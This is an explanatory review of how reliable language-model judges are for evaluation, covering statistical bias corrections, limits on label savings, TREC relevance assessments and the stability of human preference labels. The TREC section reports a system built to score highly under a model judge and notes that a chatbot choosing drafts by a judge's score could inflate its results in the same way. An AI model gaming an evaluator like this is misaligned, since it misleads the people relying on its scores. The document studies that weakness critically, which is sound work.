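With a sensitivity of 0.85, a specificity of 0.75 and an observed pass rate of 0.60, the true rate is (0.60 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.75 − 1), or 0.583. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied it to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, using a human-labelled sample to estimate sensitivity and specificity.

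This judge wrongly passes a quarter of bad answers and wrongly fails 15% of good ones. These errors cancel when the true pass rate is 62.5%, so the uncorrected rate is too high below that point and too low above it. The errors also shrink differences between models. If one model's true pass rate is ten points above another's, the uncorrected rates differ by only six points, provided the judge's error rates are the same for both.

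Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena votes for six models, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the human labels as the sample. Their 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate two good models.

The corrected estimate can be less precise than one based on human labels alone. In the example above, correcting the judge with 200 labels split evenly between good and bad answers gives a margin of about ±9 points, however many items the judge rates. If people rated 200 random answers without the judge, the margin would be about ±7. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for the corrected judge to be more precise than people alone. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 0.854, and then the judge helps only for true rates near 50%. None of the seven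 judges they tried on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini already met it.

Unlike the plain correction and the tuned weight, the error-rate formula still works when the mix of good and bad answers changes. Suppose people check the same judge on a sample in which half the answers are good, and a developer then uses it on a new model whose answers are good 70% of the time. The judge passes 55% of the sample and 67% of the new answers. The plain correction subtracts the five-point bias found in the sample and gives 62%. The tuned weight relies more on the old human labels and gives 57%. The error-rate formula gives the correct figure, 70%. In simulations of this kind of shift, Lee and colleagues found that theirs was the only one of five estimators to remain unbiased.

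### When the two rates are low, or change

The denominator of the formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J and measures how well the judge separates good answers from bad. If a judge passes 60% of good answers and 60% of bad ones, its sensitivity is 0.60, its specificity is 0.40, and J is zero. Its pass rate is then 60% whatever the true rate, so the verdicts contain no information about quality and the formula divides zero by zero. If the specificity is 0.50 instead, J is 0.10, and an error of one point in the observed pass rate moves the estimate by ten points. The estimate's variance grows with 1/J². Judges do sometimes perform near chance, for example on the outputs of some adversarial attacks.

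A poor judge does less harm when the weight is tuned. As J approaches zero, so does the best weight, and the estimate comes to rely on the human labels alone. The developer has wasted the money spent on the judge but hasn't made the estimate worse.

The judge's error rates can also change between the sample and the answers it is later used to grade. If the judge in the earlier example has a specificity of 0.65 on a new model's answers, instead of the 0.75 measured on the sample, the true pass rate is 50%, but the formula still gives 58.3%. This could easily happen when the new model's bad answers are more polished than the old model's.

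Measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every new model avoids labelling each model's answers, but it assumes the rates are the same for every model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested what happens when they differ. It compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers, using Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B as judges. The table gives Gemma 3's lead over Qwen in points.

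| Subject and judge | True lead | Raw judge | Shared error rates | Tuned weight, separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at grading Gemma 3 than Qwen. Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen. Correcting with shared error rates turned a lead of about five points into a deficit of 22 to 33 points. The confidence intervals excluded zero, so they would not have alerted a reader to the error. The tuned weight got the direction right but overstated the lead by about ten points.

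The maths results are perhaps more worrying. The judges were reasonably good, and the difference in J between the two models was small enough to be chance, yet the shared correction still made two practically equal models look clearly unequal. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, but does not treat a good result as proof that sharing is safe. Checking J for each model also requires labels for each model, which removes much of the saving from sharing a correction.

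*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a partial remedy by building the judge's error rates into the estimate. These rates can differ between regions of the output space, which helps if the developer knows where the judge's performance changes.

### The twice-the-data limit

Dorner and colleagues proved that better statistics can't extract more from the same data when verdicts are pass-or-fail, and that no method can gain more than a factor of two when the model being evaluated is stronger than the judge.

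Their setting has n items with both a true verdict and a judge's verdict, plus any number of further items with only the judge's. All are independent random draws from the same distribution. The estimator has to be unbiased whatever the model's true score and the judge's error rates, and it can't use the content of the prompts. Let *b* be the evaluated model's true score, meaning the share of its answers that deserve a pass, and *A* the judge's agreement rate with the true verdicts on that model's answers. The theorem is:

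If 0.5 ≤ *A* ≤ *b*, then ρ² ≤ 0.5, where ρ is the correlation between the true verdicts and the judge's.

It follows that n true labels with a judge are never worth more than 2n true labels without one.

Dorner and colleagues first prove that the tuned-weight estimator has the lowest variance possible for an unbiased estimator of the model's score when the score, the judge's sensitivity and its specificity are all unknown. The proof is that its variance reaches the Cramér–Rao bound. With unlimited judge verdicts, the estimator's advantage over human labels alone is a factor of 1 / (1 − ρ²). They then use calculus to check each point where ρ² could be largest under the condition on *A* and *b*, and find that it approaches 0.5 without reaching it.

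An example shows where the half comes from. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge agrees with the true verdict on 90. The most useful judge with that accuracy fails all ten bad answers and wrongly fails ten good ones, so half of its failing verdicts are false alarms. In general, a judge that is no better than the model makes at least as many errors as the model, so even if it catches every bad answer, at least half of its failing verdicts are false alarms. In the example, ρ² is 0.44, and each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. If the judge instead misses five bad answers and wrongly fails five good ones, each label is worth only about 1.25.

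This matters most when developers want to know how good their newest model is. If that model is better than any available judge, they still need at least half as many human labels as they would without a judge. Using the judge without human labels can be much worse. Suppose a judge gets 84 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and grades other models against its own answers. A model that gets the same 84 right and five more has a true score of 89, but the judge marks those five wrong and everything else right, so it gives the model 95. A model that gets ten more right has a true score of 94 but receives 90. Dorner and colleagues show that in this situation the judge always reverses the ranking. With real models the ranking was not fully reversed, but Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate, badly scrambled the order of the top ten models on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU.

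The condition *A* ≤ *b* is a sensible definition of "stronger than the judge" when judging an answer is about as hard as giving one. It fits head-to-head votes less well, because a win rate depends on the opponent. In the first example, model X wins 55% of its comparisons and the judge agrees with people on 80%, so the theorem doesn't apply, and a judge with high enough agreement could more than double the value of a label. When the win rate is near 50%, that would take agreement above about 85%, by the calculation behind the table of agreement rates.

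The experiments suggest that the limit roughly holds even when its strict conditions aren't met. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the best possible gain stayed below two for all six models, though it came close for some. On MMLU, it exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Asking the judge for a probability instead of a verdict helped a little, and pushed the gain slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than its judge. The limit is higher when the judge is clearly better than the evaluated model. It is four if the judge makes half as many errors, and 20 if it makes a tenth as many.

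### What supporters of replacement can answer

The theorem covers only unbiased estimators, and a developer might reasonably accept a small bias in exchange for much less noise. In the example with 10,000 judged items, a judge whose average is off by one point has a typical error of about 1.1 points, the same as an estimate from 2,000 human labels. On this argument, requiring an unbiased estimate loses most of the benefit of using a good judge.

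It is hard to know that the bias is only one point. If it is six points, the same 10,000 verdicts are worth only about 68 human labels. When the judge and people disagree on a fifth of items, establishing that the bias is within one point takes about 7,500 labels, and a developer with that many hardly needs the judge. Fiedler's biology results show that the bias can differ greatly between two models answering the same questions, so a developer can't safely measure it once, however carefully, and then rely on that figure.

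Supporters can also point out that many users only want a ranking, which stays correct if the judge's errors don't favour particular models. Dorner and colleagues found that a judge with only 60% accuracy and random errors ranked models on MMLU almost perfectly. This is a good argument against demanding high agreement, but human labels for several models are still needed to find out whether the errors favour some of them. Without that evidence, agreement gives very weak protection against a wrong ranking. In the worst case, correctly ranking two models that differ by two points would require a judge with 99% agreement on each.

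*AltRA-Test* makes a different objection, that correcting a judge's labels doesn't settle whether the judge may replace a human rater. That question has its own statistical tests. But a judge that passes such a test has only been shown fit to replace one rater on a panel. Passing doesn't limit the error in a win rate computed from the judge's labels alone, so a developer who publishes win rates would still need the correction.

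The strongest reply is that most models people evaluate aren't the best in the world, so developers can choose a judge that is much better than the model being evaluated. Some answers are also far easier to check than to produce. Dorner and colleagues acknowledge that the factor-of-two limit doesn't hold in these cases, and a small human sample might then be enough. Developers would still need that sample, because the number of human labels they save depends on ρ, which they can estimate only from items that both humans and the model have judged.

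### Sending only some items to people

The corrections so far fix an average but leave the judge's individual verdicts unchanged, so they don't help a developer who wants to train a reward model on 10,000 individual labels. The natural way to combine people and models here is routing, where the judge labels the items it is likely to get right and people label the rest. The developer can route items by the judge's stated confidence, or by whether its verdict stays the same when the answers switch order. The second test would have sent 11% to 21% of Han and Kim's comparisons to people.

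Suppose a judge is confident on 7,000 of 10,000 comparisons and agrees with people on 90% of them, but on only 57% of the remaining 3,000. Its overall agreement is again 80%, so about 2,000 labels differ from what people would have chosen. If people label the 3,000 doubtful comparisons, about 700 of these errors remain, compared with about 1,400 if they label 3,000 at random. Having people label the doubtful comparisons therefore removes roughly twice as many errors for the same human effort, provided the judge's confidence helps predict where it agrees with people.

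Routing can distort an average, though. The 700 remaining errors might all favour the same model, which would shift its win rate by seven points, and the confident verdicts would have no human labels to reveal the shift. Dorner and colleagues raise a similar objection to Jung, Brahman and Choi's proposal that judges should abstain when their confidence is low. If the judge abstains more often on some models' answers than on others', abstention can bias the comparison.

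The solution is to sample at random within each group and correct each group separately. If the win rate is near 50% in both groups and the judge errs equally often in both directions, 400 human labels spread without regard to confidence are worth about 625 with the tuned weight. The best split between the groups raises this to about 780. It puts about 234 labels on the comparisons where the judge is confident and 166 on the doubtful ones, because the confident group is larger and contributes more to the average.

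Dorner and colleagues looked for larger gains by dividing MMLU into its 57 subjects, because a judge might be much stronger than the evaluated model in some of them. When GPT-4 judged the stronger Claude or Llama 3.1 405B, the best possible gain never reached two in any subject. The best possible gain exceeded two in six subjects when Claude judged the weaker GPT-4, and in one subject when Llama 3.1 405B judged it.

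## The view that agreement does not show what a judge measures

A human-labelled sample shows how often a judge agrees with people but not why, and sceptics think the reason matters. Suppose good answers are usually longer than bad ones. A judge that picks the longer answer will agree with people fairly often, and a developer can correct its average with a few hundred human labels. If a new model gives short, accurate answers, or pads its answers with repetition, length stops being a sign of quality, but the judge still picks the longer answer. The developer could not have seen this coming from the earlier agreement rate, which was measured on answers where length and quality went together.

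Sceptics therefore separate reliability, which means giving stable verdicts, from validity, which means measuring what one wants to measure. A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly reliable, but its verdicts would not measure the quality of the answers. Norman and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in two judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B had a reliability above 0.95 when they judged the same comparisons again, yet they also had the strongest position bias of all 21 judges.

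Two judges can also agree with people equally often and differ greatly in what they can detect. On MT-Bench, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with people at rates within a point of each other. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, Claude Opus 4.6 picked it 96% of the time and Llama 66%. JudgeBench's questions are harder, so Llama may still judge everyday answers well.

### Edits that should and should not change a verdict

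Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant property unchanged, and change its verdict when an edit alters that property. They define S as the share of harmless edits on which a judge keeps its verdict, and R as the share of meaningful edits on which it changes its verdict.

A judge that always gives the same verdict has an S of 1 and an R of 0, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1. Neither evaluates the content, yet both average 0.5, so Chen and colleagues report S and R separately. Tests for position or verbosity bias measure only S, so a judge could pass them all without being able to tell good answers from bad.

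The property they chose was whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. One of their examples changes "results suggest M may reduce noise" to "M reduces noise". The edit adds no words and the new sentence might be true, but evidence that supports the first sentence may not support the second. Putting the original sentence in bold, by contrast, does not change what it claims.

Four of the seven kinds of meaningful edit widened the scope of a claim, for example by changing "some" to "all" or extending a result to a neighbouring field. The other three strengthened the claim without widening it, by removing a hedge, removing the conditions under which researchers observed the effect, or adding a word such as "substantially". The harmless edits changed the formatting, clause order or formality, or made the sentence longer without adding to the claim.

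One model wrote the edits, a model from a different family checked that the facts had not changed, and the judges came from other families. People decided whether each edit made the claim go further, because a model might share a blind spot with the judges. Three annotators labelled all 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence was the original, and any two of them agreed on about 85% of pairs. The majority confirmed the intended effect for 246 of the 288 meaningful edits and 96 of the 190 harmless ones, and only these edits counted towards the results.

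Many harmless edits dropped out because the annotators disagreed about those that added length. One annotator often thought that an added description, such as "aerosols, the artificially designed particles" for "aerosols", added to the sentence's claim, while the other two rarely did. Chen and colleagues had decided in advance to exclude any kind of edit with agreement below 75%, so they dropped both kinds of lengthening. S therefore doesn't cover length, the surface feature that people worry about most.

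Each of the seven judges graded the sentences on a scale. The researchers then set a cut-off for each judge so that its verdict stayed the same for at least 90% of the harmless edits.

| Judge | Kept verdict after harmless edit (S) | Changed verdict after meaningful edit (R) | R, wider scope | R, stronger claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7% | 56.1% | 62.9% | 50.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 90.6% | 44.7% | 47.4% | 42.3% |
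| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.8% | 40.8% | 47.4% | 34.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 95.8% | 30.9% | 40.5% | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.6% | 24.5% | 36.2% | 14.0% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 97.9% | 16.8% | 23.9% | 10.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 97.9% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 9.2% |
| Mean | 94.5% | 31.9% | 38.3% | 26.2% |

On average, the judges changed their verdict on only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it, and on 5.5% of the edits that should have made no difference. They changed it most often for a stronger quantifier or an extension to another field (44.5% each) and least often for a missing hedge (21%). Given the 5.5% rate for harmless edits, some of that 21% may be noise.

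Most of the judges were small, cheap models, and the best did six times as well as the worst, so a frontier model might miss far fewer changes. The grading scale may also have hidden some changes that the judges registered. GLM-4.7 Flash, for example, graded so coarsely that it had only two usable cut-offs. The study covered four domains, but the paper neither names them nor gives separate results, so it is unclear how widely the average applies. The abstract also says that scope and strength respond in opposite ways when a model is told to be accurate, but the body lists that experiment as not done.

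The comparison with people isn't quite fair either. The annotators saw the two sentences side by side, which makes a missing "may" easy to spot, whereas the judges had to grade each sentence separately. Nobody measured how often people's grades would change if they also read the sentences separately. The model that checked the edits saw both sentences together, but it flagged a broader claim for only 24% of the scope edits and 9% of the strength edits. However, the question in its prompt was whether the "scope" had changed, and that word doesn't clearly cover the loss of a hedge.

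### Predicting the labels without reading the answers

Judges may miss a lot and still do well on benchmarks. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a predictor can guess many of the benchmark labels from surface features of the text.

They built three such predictors using simple logistic regression. One used only the number of words. Another used ten counts and rates, including punctuation, line breaks, digits, capital letters and hedging words. The third used strings of three to five characters, which can pick up stylistic habits and a little of the vocabulary. None had access to the evidence behind an answer or any way to check it. The researchers trained each predictor on four-fifths of a label set and tested it on the rest, keeping items from the same source together where they could. They also repeated the procedure with shuffled labels to check that the predictors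 then did no better than chance.

The results depended on whether a predictor saw one answer or two. The preferred answers in a benchmark may have no typical length, so a predictor that sees one answer at a time learns little. But if the preferred answer is usually the shorter of the two, a predictor that sees both can use this. Judges usually see both answers on these benchmarks, so the paired results are the relevant ones. Chen and colleagues describe the paired results as covering five public label sets, but one of these, HelpSteer2, has ratings of single answers and no pairs. The table gives results for the other four, with the range for Norman and colleagues' 21 judges where there is one.

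| Label set | Surface-only predictor | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, human votes | 67.4% | 79–85% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% | 83–96% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% | – |
| RM-Bench | 54.7% | – |

Guessing would score 50%. RewardBench did worse than one might expect, given that its designers had tried to control for length by keeping preferred answers no longer than rejected ones. This reversed the length cue instead of removing it. In the released data, the preferred answer is longer in only 40.3% of pairs, so a rule that always picks the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench came closest to chance, probably because its designers wrote every answer in three styles and compared across them, so style no longer indicated the better answer.

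The problem can be much worse when the label depends on the process that generated each answer, as in a set of preference pairs that Chen and some of the same colleagues had built earlier. The surface predictors got 99.6% of those pairs right, so a judge could score almost perfectly on them without understanding any of the claims in the answers.

### What supporters of model judges can reply

Overstated scientific claims are a narrow subject. Someone choosing between two travel blog posts probably doesn't care whether a sentence has lost its "may", so a judge that misses the change could still predict that person's vote. This is a fair reply if the judge is meant to reproduce votes, but it is weaker if a developer uses the judge to score accuracy or honesty, where a missing hedge may be exactly what the judge should detect.

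Supporters can also point out that judges comfortably beat the surface predictors. On MT-Bench, the best judges are about 35 points above chance and the predictor about 17, so surface features could account for up to half of the judges' advantage over guessing. On RewardBench the share is about a quarter. Both shares are probably too high, because the predictors learned from each benchmark's own labels and a prompted judge normally hasn't. When Chen and colleagues trained a predictor on one label set and tested it on another, its kappa was only 0.16 in one case and 0.11 in the other. They could test only those two combinations, but the results suggest that the predictors had mostly learned quirks of particular benchmarks.

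A surface feature can also be a sign of real quality. A longer answer may be better because it covers something the other leaves out. Chen and colleagues say they can't tell whether the MT-Bench voters were rewarding length itself.

Agreement well above the surface baseline is good evidence that a judge responds to more than length and punctuation. It doesn't show that the judge also measures quality, because the baseline's predictors are crude and would miss a cue such as a confident tone. Claude Opus 4.6's 96% on JudgeBench is better evidence of measuring quality, since a confident tone doesn't make an answer correct. The sceptics seem right that agreement with votes is weak evidence of validity, but the strongest judges may still have it.

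### The dispute over search results

Researchers who evaluate search engines have argued about this most sharply. Many of them test their systems at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run since 1991. The systems search a fixed collection for the same set of topics, and human assessors read the top results and mark which are relevant. These relevance judgments are then used to score every system. A typical task takes six contractors two to four weeks.

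Microsoft began using language models to label search results for Bing, its search engine, in late 2022. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) describes how they chose the model and prompt by comparing candidate labels with feedback from people who had made the searches and so knew what they were looking for. By this standard, GPT-4 was 28% more accurate than typical crowd workers, and Microsoft's employees were 24% more accurate than those workers. GPT-4 cost a twentieth as much as the crowd workers.

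This partly answers the sceptics, because the searchers' own feedback is closer to what a search engine is for than an outside rater's opinion. But the result depends heavily on the prompt. In a separate test on old TREC data, 42 paraphrases of one prompt gave kappas from 0.50 to 0.72 with human assessors, and Thomas and colleagues couldn't tell from the wording which would do well. They still have trained people relabel a sample every week.

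The strongest claim for replacement came from TREC's 2024 track on systems that search for material and use it to write answers. Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, ranked 77 entries using human judgments and again using judgments from UMBRELA, a tool that prompts GPT-4o. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.89, meaning that about one in eighteen pairs of entries was ordered differently. The researchers concluded that UMBRELA can replace human assessors for ranking whole systems, but on single topics the average tau was only 0.55. They had human judgments made without the model's help for just 27 topics, and no second assessor to measure how much people would have disagreed with each other.

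Assessors also corrected UMBRELA's labels in one condition and judged only the passages it hadn't filtered out in another. Neither approach made the rankings noticeably closer to the fully human ones. This counts against some ways of combining people and models, but small improvements would be hard to detect because the assessors worked on different topics in each condition.

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, objected that the weak systems had inflated the correlation because they are easy to tell apart. Close competitors were harder to rank, as with chatbots. Among the 20 best systems, tau fell to 0.51, which means about a quarter of the pairs were in the wrong order.

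Clarke's team had also entered a system built to score well with a model judge. It collected the top 20 passages from 15 different searches and ranked them by GPT-4o's judgments. The system placed fifth under UMBRELA's judgments and 28th under the human ones.

### A judge as the ceiling

Soboroff (2024), a co-author of the study that used UMBRELA, gives the general argument behind such cases in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*. Soboroff points out that a search system and a relevance judge do the same job, since both predict which documents are relevant. If a model makes the judgments, the evaluation measures how closely a system resembles that model, and no system can score higher than the model itself.

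A better system loses marks wherever it corrects the judge's errors, just as it would if the judge graded yes-or-no questions against its own answers. A system that copies the judge's list of relevant documents gets a perfect score.

Soboroff met an early version of this problem in 2001, in an experiment that marked random documents from the systems' results as relevant. This made the best systems look like the worst. Aslam and Savell later explained why. In one year's TREC data, an average of 11 systems had found each relevant document, but only three had found each irrelevant one. So popularity was a fair guide to relevance in general, but the best systems stood out by finding documents that the others had missed.

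Soboroff accepts that a human answer key is a ceiling too. A system that finds a relevant document the assessor overlooked loses marks for it, and Soboroff regards "superhuman" scores on benchmarks of this kind as measurement error. The ceiling alone is therefore no reason to prefer human judges. Soboroff prefers them because search engines exist to serve people, which makes human judgment the right target. A practical reason is that a developer can build a model judge into a search system but can't have a human assessor read the results of every search.

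*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), which had raised the circularity problem a year earlier, suggests two ways around it. The judge might need too much computing power to run inside a search system, or it might have information that the systems lack. The first doesn't help much, because a system can search with a less demanding method and use the judge only to reorder the few results left at the end, as Clarke's team did. Soboroff accepts the second, because a model trained on human judgments for the test topics has information that the systems it grades lack, and its evaluation is useful until they get the same information. Soboroff also thinks model labels can be useful as rough training data.

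Clarke and Dietz simulated what would happen if everyone built the judge, UMBRELA, into their system, by reordering each 2024 entry's results according to UMBRELA's labels. This consistently improved the results by the human judgments, so the judge was good at finding relevant passages. But it was no longer much use for measuring the systems. Among the top 60, tau fell from about 0.84 to 0.63, and among the top five it was −0.40, so seven of the ten pairs were in the wrong order. UMBRELA gave twelve systems scores above 0.95, while the human judgments gave them between 0.68 and 0.72.

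The simulation is an extreme case, since the systems used the exact labels they were later graded against. The figure for the top five is also based on ten pairs of systems that people had scored almost equally. The inflated scores are harder to dismiss. A chatbot that drafts several answers and returns the one a judge model scores highest could get inflated scores in the same way.

The newest results partly support both sides. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) used several models together as the judge and again found that the models ranked whole systems much as humans did. The same ten systems led both lists, and the top two were in the same order. But 11 of the 45 pairs among those ten were in opposite orders, which gives a tau of 0.51, the same as Clarke and Dietz found for the top 20 a year earlier. Several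 of the ten had such close human scores that a different set of topics might also have reordered them. On individual passages, the best judges that teams submitted gave the same grade as the human assessors only 30% to 34% of the time, on a five-point scale where random guessing would match about 20%.

Whether model labels rank systems as human labels do can also depend on the score. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) reports that in earlier studies of Brazilian Portuguese collections, the two rankings were similar when the score gave more credit for relevant documents near the top, but did not match when it only counted the relevant documents in the first ten results.

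## The view that human preference labels are themselves a weak standard

Some researchers doubt that people's verdicts are a good enough standard for a language model judge, though supporters of replacement, defenders of the human sample and most sceptics all use them as the standard. If someone would vote the other way next week, or has no real view about which answer is better, a judge that reproduces their vote captures very little about their preferences.

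Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make this case most directly in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way of training a model on human preference data. Researchers have worked hard on how to combine labels from people who disagree, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that they should first check whether the labels express preferences at all.

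### Answers without an opinion

The idea comes from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions, asked months apart, were often only weakly related. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call these answers non-attitudes.

People can also form a preference while answering. They judge a treatment differently when told that 90% of patients survive than when told that 10% die. They may choose A over B, then give B the higher score when rating each one. Such a preference may be real at the time, but it could have been different if the question had been asked differently.

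Raters may also understand the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Each could answer consistently, so asking them again wouldn't reveal the difference.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent scores in PRISM, a public dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers. They found 44 cases where the same person had scored the same model's identical answer to an identical prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The average gap was 35 points. They sorted the cases into four types.

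| Type | Example | Scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference, formed while answering | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact, such as inattention | A reply that only repeated the user's question | 47, 1 | 4 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good | 63, 85 | 1 |

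They suggest that developers drop non-attitudes or give them less weight, ask better questions where people construct preferences, and fix the instructions or screen the raters where there are artifacts. Only genuine preferences are fully suitable for training.

The table covers only ratings that had already turned out to be inconsistent, so it doesn't show that 25 in 44 preference labels reflect no real preference. The researchers also classified each case partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like were classed as non-attitudes, a result that mostly follows from that rule.

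It is unclear how common such cases are in PRISM. The main analysis found gaps of 15 points or more in 136 of 683 pairs of ratings, or 20%. But only 65 of those 136 pairs involved identical answers, so in the rest the rater may have liked one answer better. An appendix gives a rate of about 55% for a much larger set of pairs, without explaining the difference.

The other dataset, PluriHarms, has 100 people's scores for how harmful it would be to answer various requests. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts in it that made the same request in different words. A rater's two scores for a pair were within 15 points 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing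 automatic shutdown.

A rater who doesn't know that boron slows the reaction could mistake the second request for a question about efficiency. This rater would have a preference but lack the relevant knowledge, and the score would be as poor a guide to harm as one from a rater with no preference.

In four other pairs, one prompt seemed clearly worse than the other. Raters scored the worse one as less harmful by more than 15 points in 8% of cases. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which were worse.

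### Removing the inconsistent raters

Unstable scores would matter less if the errors cancelled out. To test this, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and compared how much each person's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied across randomly selected prompts. A ratio near 1 means the scores varied about as much within a theme as across the random selections. Most people's ratios were below 1, but the less consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half.

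The paper reports that removing the inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by over 13 points. Both figures seem too high. The 13 points are the gap between the consistent and inconsistent halves of the raters, so removing one half would move the overall mean by only about 6.5 points. In an appendix, 17 labels flipped when panels of five came only from the consistent half, and 11 flipped when they came only from the inconsistent half. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so the 18.6% appears to combine these 28 flips. Removing the inconsistent raters would then still have flipped about 11% of the labels.

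The measure of consistency is also debatable. It classes a rater who gives every prompt about fraud a 90 as consistent and one who gives a mild question 20 and a detailed plan 90 as inconsistent, though the second may be paying closer attention. Strict raters could therefore look consistent partly because they make fewer distinctions. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would produce a better reward model.

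They also accept that many labels probably reflect stable preferences, especially where one answer is clearly better, and that comparing two concrete answers can be easier than answering an abstract survey question. This limits what we can conclude about preference votes from their results, because both datasets contain scores. Someone who gives a greeting 50 one day and 100 the next might still prefer it to a rude reply every time.

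### Two opposite lessons for model judges

High agreement with unreliable labels is weak evidence that a judge is good. Suppose raters have a real preference on 70 of 100 comparisons and none on the other 30, where they pick the longer answer 80% of the time. A judge that picks the better answer on all 70 and ignores length on the other 30 agrees with the raters on 70 + 15 = 85 comparisons. A second judge gets seven of the 70 wrong but always picks the longer answer on the other 30, so it agrees on 63 + 24 = 87. The worse judge scores higher because it shares the raters' habit of picking longer answers, which has nothing to do with quality. Collecting more votes of the same kind wouldn't change the result.

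A consistent model judge may be better than an additional unreliable human rater. Suppose people share a preference, but each vote matches it only 70% of the time, with independent errors. Two people then agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of comparisons. A judge that matches the shared preference 80% of the time agrees with any one person on 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%. A developer who rejected the judge for this low agreement would lose a judge slightly more accurate than a majority vote of three people, which matches the shared preference 78% of the time.

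Which lesson applies depends on whether people's errors are random or lean in one direction. The PluriHarms results suggest that errors in judging harm lean in one direction, so the first lesson seems safer there. The second is more plausible for everyday questions where people want roughly the same thing and sometimes misread an answer. It also requires a consistent judge, and Haldar and Hockenmaier found that judges often contradict themselves too. But a developer can run a judge several times and take the majority verdict for far less than a human panel costs.

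Asking raters to judge some items twice would help to settle whether human preference labels are a weak standard. It would show how stable their answers are, though a rater can give the same wrong answer both times. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and letting raters say that they can't judge. They estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling task.

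### When people want different things

Even stable preferences can differ between people. Suppose 60% of users consistently prefer short answers and 40% consistently prefer long ones. The majority label will always favour the short answer. A judge can match that label on every comparison, but a model trained on those labels will still annoy 40% of users. Similarly, a 50% win rate can mean that voters have no preference or that each half strongly prefers a different model.

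In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied disagreement in two datasets with several raters for each pair of answers. Not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference, they found that raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The original release of HelpSteer2 had excluded samples with high disagreement, so its users would have seen more consensus than there was.

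Three of the researchers then read 50 of the disputed pairs from each dataset and noted the likely reasons for each split, which could be several for a single pair.

| Reason for disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. Readers could reasonably prefer either. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than mistakes. They may be right, but one vote per person isn't enough to tell a settled taste for short answers from a passing mood. Ghafouri and colleagues want researchers to test for this difference.

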